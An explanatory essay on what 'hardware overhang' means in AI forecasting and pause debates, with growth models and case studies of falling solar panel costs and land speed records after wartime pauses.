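# Hardware overhang: when technologies are held back by research and when by the cost of hardware

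## Where the question came from and what hardware overhang means

A hardware overhang is usable hardware that has built up while something else holds a technology back, and that people can quickly put to use once the obstacle is gone. The term comes from artificial intelligence (AI) forecasting, where the hardware is computer chips and the worry is a sudden jump in what AI systems can do. The idea also applies to other machines. For example, engineers improve aircraft engines whether or not anyone is trying to build a faster car, so the next person who tries may be able to buy a much better engine than the last person could. Whether a large jump follows depends a good deal on whether the obstacle was an unsolved problem in the technology itself, the price of the hardware, or a war or law that kept people from using it.

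In December 2023 Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that collects evidence on how AI may develop, looked for overhangs outside AI. His post, *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, opens with a one-word summary, "No." His policy question was what would happen if a ban stopped all progress in AI capabilities worldwide for five years and then ended completely. Chip makers would keep improving chips during the ban, so AI companies could afterwards train new systems with far more compute (the amount of computation that goes into training or running a program) than before. Capabilities might then rise very fast until they were back at the level the old trend would have reached. This return towards the old trend is called catch-up growth. Heninger thought it might be worse for safety than steady progress over the same years, because researchers would have less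 time to study the most capable systems and everyone else would have less time to get used to each stage.

This argument was already familiar. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an October 2023 survey of the debate, gave it as a reason why a six-month pause could backfire. The question has come up again now that the heads of several leading AI companies say they favour a slowdown, as NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports. Heninger's contribution was to ask whether anything like an overhang had ever happened. He looked at several hundred graphs of progress in other technologies, found one case that came close, and concluded that an overhang should not be the default expectation for AI either.

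A reader replied to him under the post on the AI Impacts blog. The reader expected that many technologies develop no overhang because they are limited by research on the technology itself. For AI, the reader wrote, "the bottleneck might be compute", which will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses the most advanced AI work.

If that is right, we can learn much less about AI from Heninger's search than it seems, because most of the technologies he searched would be unlike AI in this respect. But the reply depends on two factual claims, that most technologies are held back by research in their own field and that AI is not. The reader offered no evidence for either, and either could be false.

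### Hardware, design and the two bottlenecks

Hardware here means a component or machine that the builders of a technology buy, and that can improve through work done outside that technology. Heninger calls it the input, and gives the examples of chips for AI, engines for vehicles and steel for large structures. Design is what research on the technology itself produces, such as a layout, method, algorithm or piece of software. A car gets faster when its builders find a better body shape, which is design, or when they can buy a stronger engine, which is hardware.

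A bakery can be held back by either research or the cost of hardware. Suppose a baker wants to sell a gluten-free loaf, but every attempt collapses in the oven. She has a research bottleneck, meaning that more or cheaper hardware (here, ovens) would help little until she finds a better design (here, a recipe).

Suppose another baker has a recipe that works, and nearby cafés would buy two hundred loaves a day, but his one oven bakes only forty. He needs four more ovens to meet the demand and can't afford them. This is a cheap-hardware bottleneck, in which a workable design exists but progress has to wait until enough hardware becomes affordable.

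Real cases are less clear-cut than the bakery example. Builders can often make up for a clumsy design with more hardware, or for poor hardware with a clever design, so a technology may be held back by both at once. It is more useful to ask whether an improvement in design or in hardware would now advance the technology further.

Heninger also distinguished outside pauses, caused by war, law or policy, from technical stalls, caused by unsolved problems in the technology itself. He wanted only outside pauses as comparisons, because a ban on AI would be one, and he set technical stalls aside as less interesting even where fast progress followed them.

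### Enough machines before the program exists

The phrase "hardware overhang" is older than the argument about pauses and originally had a different meaning. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined a popular prediction that computers more powerful than a human brain would become cheap within several decades, and that someone would write the software for human-level AI within about two decades after that. Critics usually attacked the second part, arguing that owning a fast computer does not mean knowing what program to run on it.

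Shulman and Sandberg asked what follows if the critics are right. Anders Sandberg set out the reasoning in a blog post on their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If the software is fairly easy to write, the first human-level AI will arrive about as soon as the largest computer a project can afford is able to run it. Little computing power will be left over for extra copies, and further growth will have to wait for more machines. If the software is hard to write, chips will keep improving for years after they have become good enough. When somebody writes the program, there will be far more hardware than one copy needs, and its owners can immediately run many copies, a faster one, or a bigger one. Sandberg called that surplus a "hardware overhang".

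The surplus could be large. Suppose the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every two years, and the program arrives twenty years after a machine able to run it first came within budget. After those ten doublings, the sum that once bought enough hardware to run one copy would buy enough to run 1,024.

By this argument, sceptics who think the software is very hard to develop should expect human-level AI to arrive late, but also abruptly. Sandberg found it difficult to argue coherently for an arrival that was both late and smooth.

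Others took up the idea with small changes. Salamon (2011) stressed speed, arguing that if software is the limiting factor, then by the time people have designed it there may be enough hardware to run it far faster than human thought. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, called the idea "computing overhang" and imagined the new program being copied across the world's cheap computers until AIs outnumbered people.

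AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) turned this into a reference definition, under which an overhang exists when there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time someone develops the software for them. The hardware need not be idle, since its owners could divert it from other work. The page also describes the alternative, in which the software is developed before the hardware to run it is cheap. The first powerful AI would then be very expensive and, for a while, rare.

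A participant in a 2014 online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* raised a good objection to this story, under the heading *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*. If hardware is cheap and useful, and can partly substitute for good software, why wouldn't the project already have been using a great deal of it? Another participant suggested that the right program might not work at all until, suddenly, it does, so extra machines would not have helped beforehand. This is possible, but as the same person admitted, the program's sudden success would then need explaining. An overhang of this kind requires a period when hardware is plentiful but does little good.

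### Machines that improve while a rule limits their use

Heninger and most people arguing about a pause in 2023 used "overhang" in a second sense. Zach Stein-Perlman defined this sense most carefully in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, three months before Heninger's post. By his definition, there is an overhang to the extent that leading AI companies could quickly increase their systems' capabilities "if they wanted to and were allowed to", mainly by using more compute in training. He proposed measuring it in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If a law capped training at 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the companies could otherwise have gone straight to 10^28, the overhang would be two orders of magnitude.

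The size of the overhang depends on how long the restriction lasts and how fast hardware improves during that time. Assuming the same two-year doubling as before, companies could buy about 5.7 times as much compute for the same money after a five-year ban. Bigger budgets and a larger supply of chips would add to that.

Stein-Perlman set two conditions for any of this to produce a jump in capabilities. First, the restriction has to end suddenly, or companies have to find a way around it, because a limit that rises slowly releases the stock slowly. Second, the companies have to be able to catch up. He contrasted two simple models. In one, a company returns to an underlying curve of progress as soon as it is allowed to. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so a two-year pause leaves capabilities two years behind permanently. He thought the truth was somewhere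 between the two but did not know where. One reason to doubt full catch-up is that engineers learn from each large training run how to do the next.

Another difference from the 2010 idea is that Sandberg was concerned with the hardware for running a finished program, while Stein-Perlman measures the hardware for making a new one. The two amounts can differ greatly. A reader of *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 graphics chips, and that a copy could run on about eight. Stein-Perlman agreed, in a reply on the AI Impacts blog, that people had used "overhang" for the low cost of running a trained system, but thought that use had become less common.

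Recent work supports him. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models the effect of slowing AI down, assumes that installed compute keeps growing whatever a company does. A company that pauses therefore reaches every later level of capability with more compute than it would have had without the pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses "the overhang worry" for the possibility that faster catch-up after a pause adds to the danger, and notes that Bostrom now lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause can backfire. In 2014, Bostrom used nearly the same phrase for what happens when algorithms arrive later than the hardware to run them.

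### New programs on old machines

A third use of the term comes from people who want to measure the overhang. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 post about computer chess, defines it as a situation where enough compute is available but the algorithms are "suboptimal". Its author slowed a modern chess program down to the speed of older computers and estimated that it would have played at world-champion level on a 1994 desktop computer, three years before IBM beat the world champion with a supercomputer. *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, gives a similar definition, in which new algorithms make far better use of existing computing power.

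This differs from the 2010 meaning, although better software is the missing piece in both. Sandberg had in mind a technology that did not exist until someone wrote the program, whereas chess programs already existed in 1994 and later improved. Any technology whose design has improved will show this sort of overhang if somebody tries the new design on old hardware, so finding one is weak evidence that a jump was ever close. People can also measure it only afterwards, and no one in 1994 could have used the surplus because no one had the later program.

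Stein-Perlman made a related point in *Taboo “compute overhang”*. He had asked some friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got different answers, the most common being that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thought this definition was useless because people with good enough methods could train such an AI on very little hardware, so "enough" is meaningless unless the methods are specified. He advised avoiding the term or else defining it every time.

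### Why the meanings have to stay apart

In the 2010 meaning, nobody knows how to write the program, and only research can change that, not a law. In the pause meaning, engineers have a design that they expect to work better with more compute, but they lack permission to use the hardware, and the wait may end on a date set by law. The first baker, whose loaves collapse, gains nothing even if ovens get cheaper for years. The second could be in the same position only if an inspector had closed his shop, and he would know what to buy when it reopened.

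Evidence about one case therefore does not carry over to the other. Heninger deliberately left out technical stalls, so his "No" applies to bans and wars. It should not reassure anyone who fears a late discovery made when fast chips are already plentiful. The chess measurement shows how much programs improved, but it is not evidence about what companies would do after a ban.

Mixing the meanings also produces an apparent contradiction. Heninger's reader held that technologies limited by their own research do not develop an overhang, whereas on Sandberg's account those are exactly the technologies that do. When compute is the limit, the positions are reversed. The reader thought this limit was why AI might have an overhang after a pause, while the 2018 definition treats software that arrives before cheap hardware as the alternative to an overhang. Each side reasons sensibly from its own definition,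 but a forecaster who knows only that AI is short of compute, or only that it is short of ideas, cannot tell from that whether to expect a jump.

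## How to tell whether research or cheap hardware is the bottleneck

The likely size of the jump depends partly on whether more hardware can make up for a weak design. A wasteful program can be run on extra chips, but the first baker's recipe would be no better with more ovens. Two simple models illustrate the difference, using invented growth rates.

### When more hardware can make up for a weaker design

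Suppose that a technology's effective input is the product of three things:

effective input = A × h × S

A is the output a design gets from each unit of hardware, h is the amount of hardware a dollar buys, and S is the number of dollars spent. Better algorithms raise A, cheaper chips raise h, and bigger budgets raise S. Total output is A × h × S, so an increase in one factor can make up for a shortfall in another. A team whose design gets half as much output from each unit of hardware can keep up by using twice as much hardware.

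Suppose A grows threefold every year, h 1.4-fold and S 2.5-fold. Effective input then grows 10.5-fold a year, or about 128,000-fold over five years. Now suppose a law stops all work on the technology for five years, while chip makers carry on as before. When the law ends, developers have a five-year-old design and their old budget, but each dollar buys 5.4 times as much hardware.

Growth of this kind compounds, so it is fairer to compare the 5.4-fold gain with the factor of 128,000 on a log scale, by counting doublings. The developers missed about 17 doublings, and cheaper hardware recovers about 2.4 of them, or 14%. At the old rate of progress, that gain would have taken a little under nine months.

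They would recover much more if investors immediately spent what they would have been spending without the halt. Cheaper hardware and restored spending together would give a 525-fold gain, or 53% of the missed growth. The remaining 243-fold gain would still be missing because nobody did design research for five years.

| What has caught up on the day the halt ends | Immediate gain | Share of missed growth (log scale) | Equivalent in years of earlier progress |
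|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware per dollar | 5.4x | 14% | 0.7 |
| Hardware per dollar and spending | 525x | 53% | 2.7 |
| Hardware per dollar and design | 1,307x | 61% | 3.1 |
| All three | 128,000x | 100% | 5 |

The row in which design has caught up would apply if the law limited only the use of large amounts of hardware and let researchers keep improving their methods. The row probably overstates that progress. In his AI Impacts post on the cruxes for overhang, Stein-Perlman doubted that AI companies could easily move staff from building bigger systems to finding better algorithms. He also pointed out that some algorithmic improvements only become possible, or worth using, at larger scales.

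These percentages depend heavily on where progress came from before the halt. Suppose a technology uses the same chips, but its design improves by only 5% a year and its budget never changes. Its effective input would have grown about 6.9-fold in five years without a halt, and cheaper hardware alone would give back 87% of that. Since the chips improve at the same rate in both examples, a forecaster has to know how much of the technology's past progress came from hardware, as well as the hardware's price trend. Even a full recovery of effective input need not bring an equal gain in capability, since a tenfold increase in input may make a system only slightly better.

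### When it cannot

In the other model, hardware and design cannot substitute for each other at all, so the less advanced of the two determines performance. If the hardware is good enough for level eight but the design is only good enough for level three, the technology performs at level three, and better hardware does not improve it.

Suppose that the amount of hardware a dollar buys doubles every two years, and that a project could first afford enough to run a certain program in 2000, but nobody writes the program until 2010. By then, hardware per dollar has doubled five times, so the project can run 32 copies for what one would have cost in 2000. This is the surplus Sandberg describes, after a shorter wait. A plot of performance from 2000 to 2010 would be flat, even though the hardware was improving the whole time.

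How much the 32 copies matter depends on the job. Thirty-two copies of a translation program can translate 32 books at once, but putting 32 engines in a car won't make it go 32 times as fast. In AI the number of copies could be far larger, because training a system takes much more hardware than running it. Stein-Perlman observed on the AI Impacts blog that nobody might have a capability before a single training run, and afterward anyone with the trained system could run many copies of it.

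In the same model, suppose someone instead writes the program six years before the project can afford the hardware. Because the price halves every two years, the hardware for one copy initially costs eight times the project's budget. A buyer with eight times that budget can run the program immediately, one with four times the budget waits two years, one with twice the budget waits four, and the original project waits six. Anyone who knows how fast the price is falling can estimate when the next group of buyers will be able to afford it.

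Many real technologies probably follow this second model until somebody finds a design that works at all, and the first model after that.

### Which bottleneck, and is there a pause?

Heninger's reader on the AI Impacts blog describes a wait that ends when a pause ends, while Sandberg describes one that ends with a discovery, so their claims don't actually contradict each other.

| | No outside pause | An outside pause that later ends |
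|---|---|---|
| Cheap-hardware bottleneck | The first versions are costly and rare. The technology then spreads gradually as hardware gets cheaper. | Affordable hardware builds up while the rule keeps people from using it. Catch-up growth can follow once the rule ends, if money and skilled people return. |
| Research bottleneck | Hardware builds up until someone finds a design. A jump follows, on a date that nobody can read from the price trend. | If the pause stops research, little happens when it ends, and the design arrives later. If research continues, a design may be ready by then, and the jump can come at once. |

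A research bottleneck prevents an overhang when a pause stops research, because researchers go back to the same unsolved problem when the pause ends. But the pause still makes the eventual jump bigger, because hardware keeps getting cheaper. If the program in the example above had needed ten years of research and a five-year ban had interrupted the work, the program would have arrived in 2015, when the project could have run about 181 copies instead of 32.

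The claim can fail if the pause allows research to continue. Researchers might find the missing design in the third year of a ban on large projects. By the fifth year, the hardware and the design would both be ready, and large projects could start as soon as the ban ended.

The table is only useful if we can tell which row a technology belongs in. Five tests help with that, though each can mislead.

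### Would ten times the hardware help today's design?

The most direct test is to run the current design on ten times as much hardware and measure how much it improves. A large improvement suggests that the cost of hardware is the bottleneck, and almost no improvement suggests that research is. If nobody can afford ten times the hardware, engineers can run the design on a tenth and a hundredth of their current hardware, plot the results, and extrapolate.

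The trend may change just past the last point anyone has measured. In his AI Impacts post, Stein-Perlman described two extremes for AI. In one, money converts efficiently into compute and capability depends on compute alone. In the other, once a training run is much larger than any before, extra spending on it achieves practically nothing. He again expected the truth to lie in between.

The result also depends on how long the engineers have. A design suited to today's hardware may waste most of a tenfold increase in hardware until they have spent a year adapting it. A test that ends before then understates what the hardware can do, while one that includes the extra year also measures design work. The result also depends on whether we count more output as help, or only a better product. Ten more ovens would let the second baker sell more bread without improving it.

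### The swap test

If both the design and the hardware have changed, we can estimate how much each contributed by running the old design on new hardware and the new design on old hardware. People have done this with chess programs, among other things.

Suppose an old program on an old computer solves 10 puzzles an hour. On a new computer, it solves 20. A new program solves 30 on the old computer and 60 on the new one. The new computer doubles the output and the new program triples it, which together account for the whole sixfold gain.

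If the new program had solved 120 puzzles on the new computer, there would be a further doubling that neither the program nor the computer could produce alone. This might happen because the program needs more memory than the old computer had. In an extreme case, the old program runs no better on the new computer, and the new program doesn't run at all on the old one. Each swap then shows no gain, even though the two changes together greatly improve the result. This happens when the scarcer input limits performance, and there is no sensible way to divide the gain between research and hardware.

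The test can also overstate how much better design contributed. Researchers may have found the new program by trying thousands of versions on fast modern machines. In that case, the program runs well on the old computer, but they couldn't have discovered it there.

For AI, the experiment is sometimes only hypothetical. Stein-Perlman asked how much weaker than GPT-4 a system trained at the same scale in 2018 would have been. A system nearly as good would suggest that AI companies had mainly been waiting for compute, while a much weaker one would suggest that the research in between had mattered more.

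### Dividing up the fall in the cost of solar panels

Building 1980 solar panels in a 2012 factory to see what they cost would be impractical, so for physical goods, researchers calculate the effect of the swap instead. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) does this for the standard silicon panel, whose cost fell from $29.07 to $1.08 per watt (in 2015 dollars) between 1980 and 2012.

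They began with an equation for what a panel costs to make. In simplified form, it is

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) ÷ (panel power × yield)

Factory costs include labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment wear. Yield is the share of production that isn't faulty. In the equation, factory costs per panel also fall as plants get bigger, by about 46% for a plant ten times the size.

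Dividing up the saving is harder than writing the equation, because the causes multiply. Say a part costs $8, and its price and the amount used both halve, so that it ends up costing $2. Whichever change we count first seems to save $4 and the other only $2. The method avoids this by treating both changes as happening together in many tiny steps:

saving credited to a change = average cost × ln(size of the change)

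Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the average cost is the total saving divided by ln of the factor by which the cost fell. In the example, this is $6 ÷ ln 4, or about $4.33. Multiplying it by ln 2 gives a saving of $3 for each halving, and the two savings add up to the full $6.

For the real panels, the cost of silicon fell from $10.88 to $0.56 per watt between 1980 and 2001, and this formula gives an average of $3.48. The price of silicon fell 3.5-fold over the same years, from $126 to $36 a kilogram. Multiplying the average by ln 3.5, which is about 1.25, shows that the lower price accounts for roughly $4.40 of the saving per watt. Kavlak and colleagues repeated this for each part of the equation and then judged what kind of activity had produced each change.

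| What changed, 1980–2012 | Share of the fall in cost | Activity credited |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight converted to electricity, 8% to 15.2% | 23% | Research |
| Cost of materials other than silicon | 21% | Half research, half larger scale |
| Price of silicon | 16% | Chip industry until 2001, then larger scale |
| Silicon used for a given area of wafer | 14% | Research |
| Size of each silicon wafer, 90 to 243 cm² | 11% | Research |
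| Typical plant, 1 to 1,000 megawatts a year | 11% | Larger scale |
| Yield, 75% to 95% | 7% | Practice in routine production |
| Other changes in factory costs | −4% | Unclear |

Over the whole period, research accounts for 59% of the fall, larger scale for 22% and routine practice for 7%. Panel makers therefore seem to have depended more on better designs and processes than on cheaper purchased inputs. Bigger plants became more important over time, accounting for 8% of the fall before 2001 and 36% afterwards, while the share from better conversion of sunlight dropped from 24% to 12%.

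The equation can also be used in place of the ten-times test. Starting from 2012 costs, it implies that plants ten times larger would make panels about 16% cheaper. Panels that converted a quarter more sunlight would be 20% cheaper per watt. Cutting the price of silicon by a quarter would reduce the cost of panels by less than 4%, but would have reduced it by about 9% in 1980, when silicon made up 37% of the cost. The effect of a purchased input's price can therefore shrink a lot over a few decades.

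These shares are uncertain. An earlier analysis by Gregory Nemet (2006) attributed 46% of the fall in cost up to 2001 to larger plants, while Kavlak and colleagues attributed 8% to them. Nemet assumed that larger plants lower every cost, including materials, and he left out materials other than silicon. The disagreement is largely about which costs depend on plant size. A forecaster would reach very different conclusions about what had held solar power back depending on which paper they read.

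It is also uncertain how much of the fall came from outside the solar industry. This matters because outside progress would have continued if solar development had stopped. Kavlak and colleagues gave a rough upper limit of 23% by adding up the savings from cheaper silicon, larger wafers and other changes in factory costs. But factory costs not tied to plant size rose over the period, which lowered the total. Leaving them out would raise it to about 27%, so 23% is doubtful as an upper limit.

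Later work gives another reason to doubt the limit. The 2018 paper counts wire saws, which slice silicon into thin wafers, under factory costs and mentions that they improved partly in other industries. *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* (Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues, 2025) estimated that switching to wire saws would have cut the cost of a 1980 panel from about $29 to $24 per watt. About 88% of that reduction would have come from wasting less silicon, but the 2018 paper credited savings in silicon to solar research.

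The wire saw also shows how much these figures depend on what else the researchers hold fixed. The 2025 study estimates that wire saws saved $4.66 of silicon per watt, but in the 2018 study all reductions in silicon use from 1980 to 2012, including those from wire saws, saved only $4.02 per watt. The figures are compatible because the 2025 figure values the saved silicon at 1980 prices, when it was very expensive, while the 2018 figure spreads the saving over years when silicon was getting cheaper anyway.

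The answer also depends on whose technology we are asking about, so it helps to specify the industry. A more efficient solar panel is a better design for the company that makes it, but purchased hardware for the company that installs it. *Mechanisms of hardware and soft technology evolution* (Klemun, Kavlak and colleagues, 2023) studied complete solar installations. According to MIT News, better ways of planning, permitting and installing contributed only 10 to 15% of the total fall in cost. Improvements in the physical equipment accounted for most of the rest. Installers were therefore mostly waiting for cheap hardware, while their suppliers were mostly doing research. The same can be true of AI companies and the chip makers that supply them.

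### Who else buys the hardware?

Hardware only builds up during a pause if somebody keeps improving it, as Heninger pointed out in his AI Impacts post on overhangs. Builders of extremely fast cars buy almost none of the world's jet engines, whereas AI developers are among the main buyers of graphics chips and the only buyers of some specialised ones. A ban on AI progress would therefore remove much of the incentive to improve those chips.

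We can test whether hardware progress depends on a technology by finding out what share of the hardware goes to it. If the share is small, the hardware will probably keep improving whatever happens to the technology, but if it is large, a pause in developing the technology would slow the hardware too.

The share can change quickly, though. Before 2000, the chip industry used more than 80% of the world's purified silicon, and solar companies relied on wafers that chip makers had rejected. Solar demand overtook chip demand around 2006, and by 2012 about 90% of the silicon went into solar cells. A halt to solar power in 1995 would hardly have affected silicon producers, but a halt in 2012 would have eliminated most of their sales. Silicon might even have become cheaper in the short run, since the plants would still have existed but had few buyers. During a longer halt, producers would have had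 little reason to build better plants.

Hardware that already has other buyers may also not suit a new use. Kavlak and colleagues (2025) listed 81 innovations that lowered the cost of solar installations, many of them from the semiconductor and electronics industries. Most still needed work before solar companies could use them. For example, electronics firms already had silver pastes for printing circuits, but most didn't suit a silicon surface, so solar researchers had to develop new ones. A forecaster who counts all the cheap hardware in neighbouring industries will overestimate how much is ready for use.

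### When did each part become affordable?

For a technology that already exists, we can list everything it needed and find out when each item became good enough and cheap enough. If the last item to do so was a purchased part, and the technology appeared soon after, cheap hardware was probably the bottleneck. If every part had been affordable for decades, the builders more likely lacked a design.

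In Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, Jason Crawford similarly argues that we should start counting the wait only once an invention is both technically possible and worth paying for. A light bulb that burns out too quickly for practical use doesn't count. Crawford had wondered why navies took until the late 1700s to adopt flag signalling, a seemingly simple idea, until he learned that sailors needed telescopes on board to make out the flags at a distance. Telescopes had come late, so the wait was much shorter than it looked.

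Even when all the parts are available, someone has to have the idea, find time and money, and try things that fail. Crawford thinks a delay of several years is normal for a recent invention, and several decades for one from the 18th or 19th century. His recent example is the several years between the first popular smartphones and the first successful ride-hailing apps. Research can therefore be a bottleneck even when an invention comes soon after the last part becomes available. A long gap may mean that the research was hard, but it may also mean that few people were trying or that few would have bought the result.

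The main weakness of this test is hindsight. We list the parts by looking at the version that succeeded, and if we search hard enough, we can nearly always find a part that arrived late. Crawford wrote that he couldn't immediately think of a gap his model failed to explain. A reader of Roots of Progress replied that the model could explain any delay by appealing to social conditions, which makes it hard to prove wrong. The test is more convincing if someone writes down the parts, and how good each has to be, before looking up the dates.

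### How fast could hardware and money move?

This test is about how abruptly things would change once the bottleneck was gone, whereas the other tests help to identify it. In the multiplying model, 53% of the missed growth is recovered if spending can jump to its old path, but only 14% if it can't.

Suppose spending catches up gradually after the halt, growing 6.25-fold a year instead of the usual 2.5-fold. It would take five years to return to the path it would have followed without the halt. That is fast growth, but people would see it coming. If spending only resumed its old growth rate, it would stay about 98 times below that path permanently.

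To estimate how quickly a technology could scale up, we can ask how much suitable hardware already exists, who owns it, whether they could switch it to the new use within weeks, and how long new factories take to build. New supply can lag demand by years. When solar companies' demand for silicon grew, there was a shortage from 2005 to 2008 and prices surged, even though the companies had money and a working product, and silicon producers were keen to expand.

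Skilled people may take longer to regain than hardware. Heninger suggested in his AI Impacts post that investors might come back quickly after a ban, but that researchers who had moved to other fields would take longer to win back. Stein-Perlman added that AI progress normally helps fund itself, because better systems bring in revenue, investment and staff. A company that could not release anything new for five years would miss out on all of these, and might struggle to raise the budget that the 53% figure assumes.

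This is the hardest of the five tests to do in advance. We can count chips and factories, but how much investors would spend after a ban ends depends on what they expect then, including whether they think the ban might return.

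## Land speed records and nuclear power: what happened after outside pauses

Heninger went through two collections of data to find out how often catch-up growth follows an outside pause. The first was a set of 21 case studies that AI Impacts had already compiled, most of which track only the best performance achieved by a given date, such as the speed of the fastest car. The second was the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries, most of which give a technology's average cost and the quantity produced over time. Together, the collections provided several hundred graphs.

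He looked for a clear trend, followed by a flat stretch and then a fast return to the trend. When he found this pattern, he checked whether an outside pause followed by better inputs had caused it. He also tried to think of technologies that a government had banned and later fully legalized again.

Only the land speed record graph showed faster growth after an outside pause. The optical fibre graph best matched the shape expected from an overhang, but its stall was technical.

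### What the search could miss

The strength of Heninger's result depends on how many outside pauses he found, because a graph without one is not evidence of what happens after a pause. He had several hundred graphs but doesn't report how many pauses they contained.

If there were only five pauses and none led to catch-up growth, the true rate could still be as high as 45%, because five in a row without it would then happen about one time in twenty (0.55^5 is about 0.05). By the same calculation, thirty pauses without catch-up growth would rule out any rate much above 10%. The two world wars probably interrupted many of the series, but bans that end completely are much rarer, and a ban is the comparison he wanted for AI.

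The choice of cases also matters, because AI Impacts gathered its case studies to look for sudden jumps, not pauses. That should have made dramatic recoveries easier to find, but it gave little reason to include a technology that recovered slowly after a ten-year ban. A technology stopped by law in its infancy has no earlier trend to return to. Someone scanning graphs by eye could also easily overlook a partial recovery, such as a third of the lost ground over ten years.

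One reader of the post suggested studying patent expirations instead. A patent on an important input expires on a known date, and the input's price may fall quickly afterwards. Researchers could then check whether cheaper hardware produces a jump, without needing to find a government that had lifted a ban.

### From 368 to 601 mph

In August 1939 the British driver John Cobb averaged 368 mph over a mile at the Bonneville Salt Flats in Utah, in a car with two Napier Lion aircraft engines. He had to make two runs in opposite directions so that a tailwind couldn't help him. Britain was at war within two weeks, and nobody broke his record until he came back in 1947 and reached 394 mph. That record stood for almost 16 years, until jet cars broke it.

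| Date | Driver and car | Engine | Speed over one mile (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1939 | John Cobb, Railton Special | Two piston aircraft engines | 368 |
| September 1947 | John Cobb, Railton Mobil Special | Two piston aircraft engines | 394 |
| August 1963 | Craig Breedlove, Spirit of America | J47 jet | 407 |
| 2 October 1964 | Tom Green, Wingfoot Express | J46 jet | 413 |
| 5 October 1964 | Art Arfons, Green Monster | J79 jet | 434 |
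| 13 October 1964 | Craig Breedlove, Spirit of America | J47 jet | 469 |
| 15 October 1964 | Craig Breedlove, Spirit of America | J47 jet | 526 |
| 27 October 1964 | Art Arfons, Green Monster | J79 jet | 537 |
| 2 November 1965 | Craig Breedlove, Sonic 1 | J79 jet | 555 |
| 7 November 1965 | Art Arfons, Green Monster | J79 jet | 577 |
| 15 November 1965 | Craig Breedlove, Sonic 1 | J79 jet | 601 |

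Heninger found that the jet cars did not quite get back to a trend line based on 1920 to 1940, though the remaining gap was fairly large. A straight line fitted to the records of 1922 to 1939 rises by about 14 mph a year. By August 1963 it would have reached about 692 mph, so Breedlove's 407 mph was 285 mph short. By November 1965 the line had reached about 724 mph and the record was 123 mph short. Drivers had closed a little over half of the gap in 27 months, moving the record from twenty years behind the old trend to nine.

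The record then fell behind the old trend again. A rocket car reached 622 mph in 1970, and the British jet car ThrustSSC set the present record of 763 mph in 1997, about 400 mph below the trend line. Progress would probably have slowed anyway, because the power needed to overcome air resistance rises with roughly the cube of speed. By that rule, a car needs more than three times as much power at 600 mph as at 400.

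How big the jump looks depends on the trend used for comparison. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* puts progress at 1.8 mph a year before Green's record of October 1964 and at 164 mph a year from then to the end of 1965. At the slower rate, the 21 mph that Arfons added three days after Green's record counts as a discontinuity of 12 years. At the pre-war rate, it would have been about 18 months of progress. When AI Impacts fitted one straight line to the whole history of the record, every advance amounted to less than ten years of progress. A long pause makes the recent trend very slow, so almost any advance that follows will look like a discontinuity.

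An earlier pause was not followed by catch-up growth. The record hardly moved between 1909 and 1922, a period that includes the First World War, and Heninger found similar growth before and after the pause. That war also produced much stronger aircraft engines, which record cars were using by the mid-1920s. Of the two wars that interrupted the series, only the Second World War was followed by a spurt, which came 18 years after the fighting ended.

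### Engines at scrap prices

Heninger argues that the war stopped record attempts while engines kept improving, and that private buyers could not easily get a jet engine until after the Boeing 707 airliner entered service in 1958. But the war can't explain much of the wait after 1945, because Cobb was racing again in 1947 with the same type of engine he had used in 1939.

The airliner doesn't seem to have mattered much either, since the engines came from military surplus. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Bonneville Jet Wars*, Breedlove paid $500 for his J47, the engine of the F-86 Sabre fighter, and Arfons paid $600 for his J79, the engine of the F-104 Starfighter. General Electric refused to give Arfons a service manual, so he rebuilt the engine without one.

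The price of a jet engine fell to almost nothing once the armed forces no longer wanted it. This looks like a case where the cost of hardware held back progress, since amateurs could not have paid what an air force paid for a new engine. Heninger notes that the land speed record had little strategic or economic value and attracted little money. He suggests that if it had been more important, someone might have built a jet car earlier and progress would have been smoother.

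Most land speed record holders from 1924 onwards used aircraft engines, including the Liberty, the Napier Lion and the Rolls-Royce R. Governments paid to develop such engines because they wanted better aircraft. The few record-car builders bought only one or two engines each, which had no effect on that spending, so an 18-year ban on record attempts would not have slowed engine development. Aviation also supplied some of the cars' design. Breedlove's team included a Lockheed engineer, and the body of his 1965 car used a method of reducing drag near the speed of sound that had already made a jet fighter faster.

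Unlike jet engines, which had kept improving while nobody was breaking the record, tyres for record cars improved only when someone ordered them, because hardly anyone but record-breakers needed tyres that could survive 500 mph on the ground. Donald Campbell, a British record-breaker who started planning his car Bluebird in 1956, had to have his made specially, and Dunlop built a new rig to test them. The tyres were the only part that limited Bluebird's performance, according to a 1960 report quoted in The Engineer's *An automobile designed with a target speed of 500mph in mind*.

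### Did the driven-wheel rule delay the jet car?

From 1924, international rules required a record car's engine to drive its wheels. A jet car's wheels only roll, because the exhaust pushes the car forward. The Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), which governs car records, still insisted on driven wheels in the 1950s, according to Motor Sport's *Flying Caduceus jet car heads to auction* (2026). It refused to recognise Breedlove's 1963 speed. His car had three wheels, so he turned to the motorcycle federation, but its rules also required a driven wheel. According to The Classic MotorCycle's *The way we were*, the federation had to create a special category for him.

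The rules changed just as the jet cars appeared. The Southern California Timing Association, which runs speed trials in the United States, created a class for jet-propelled vehicles in 1962, and the FIA approved it in 1964, according to *History of Automobile World Records* (Seherr-Thoss, 1987). In December 1964 the two federations agreed that the fastest speed either had certified would be the land speed record, whether or not the engine drove the wheels.

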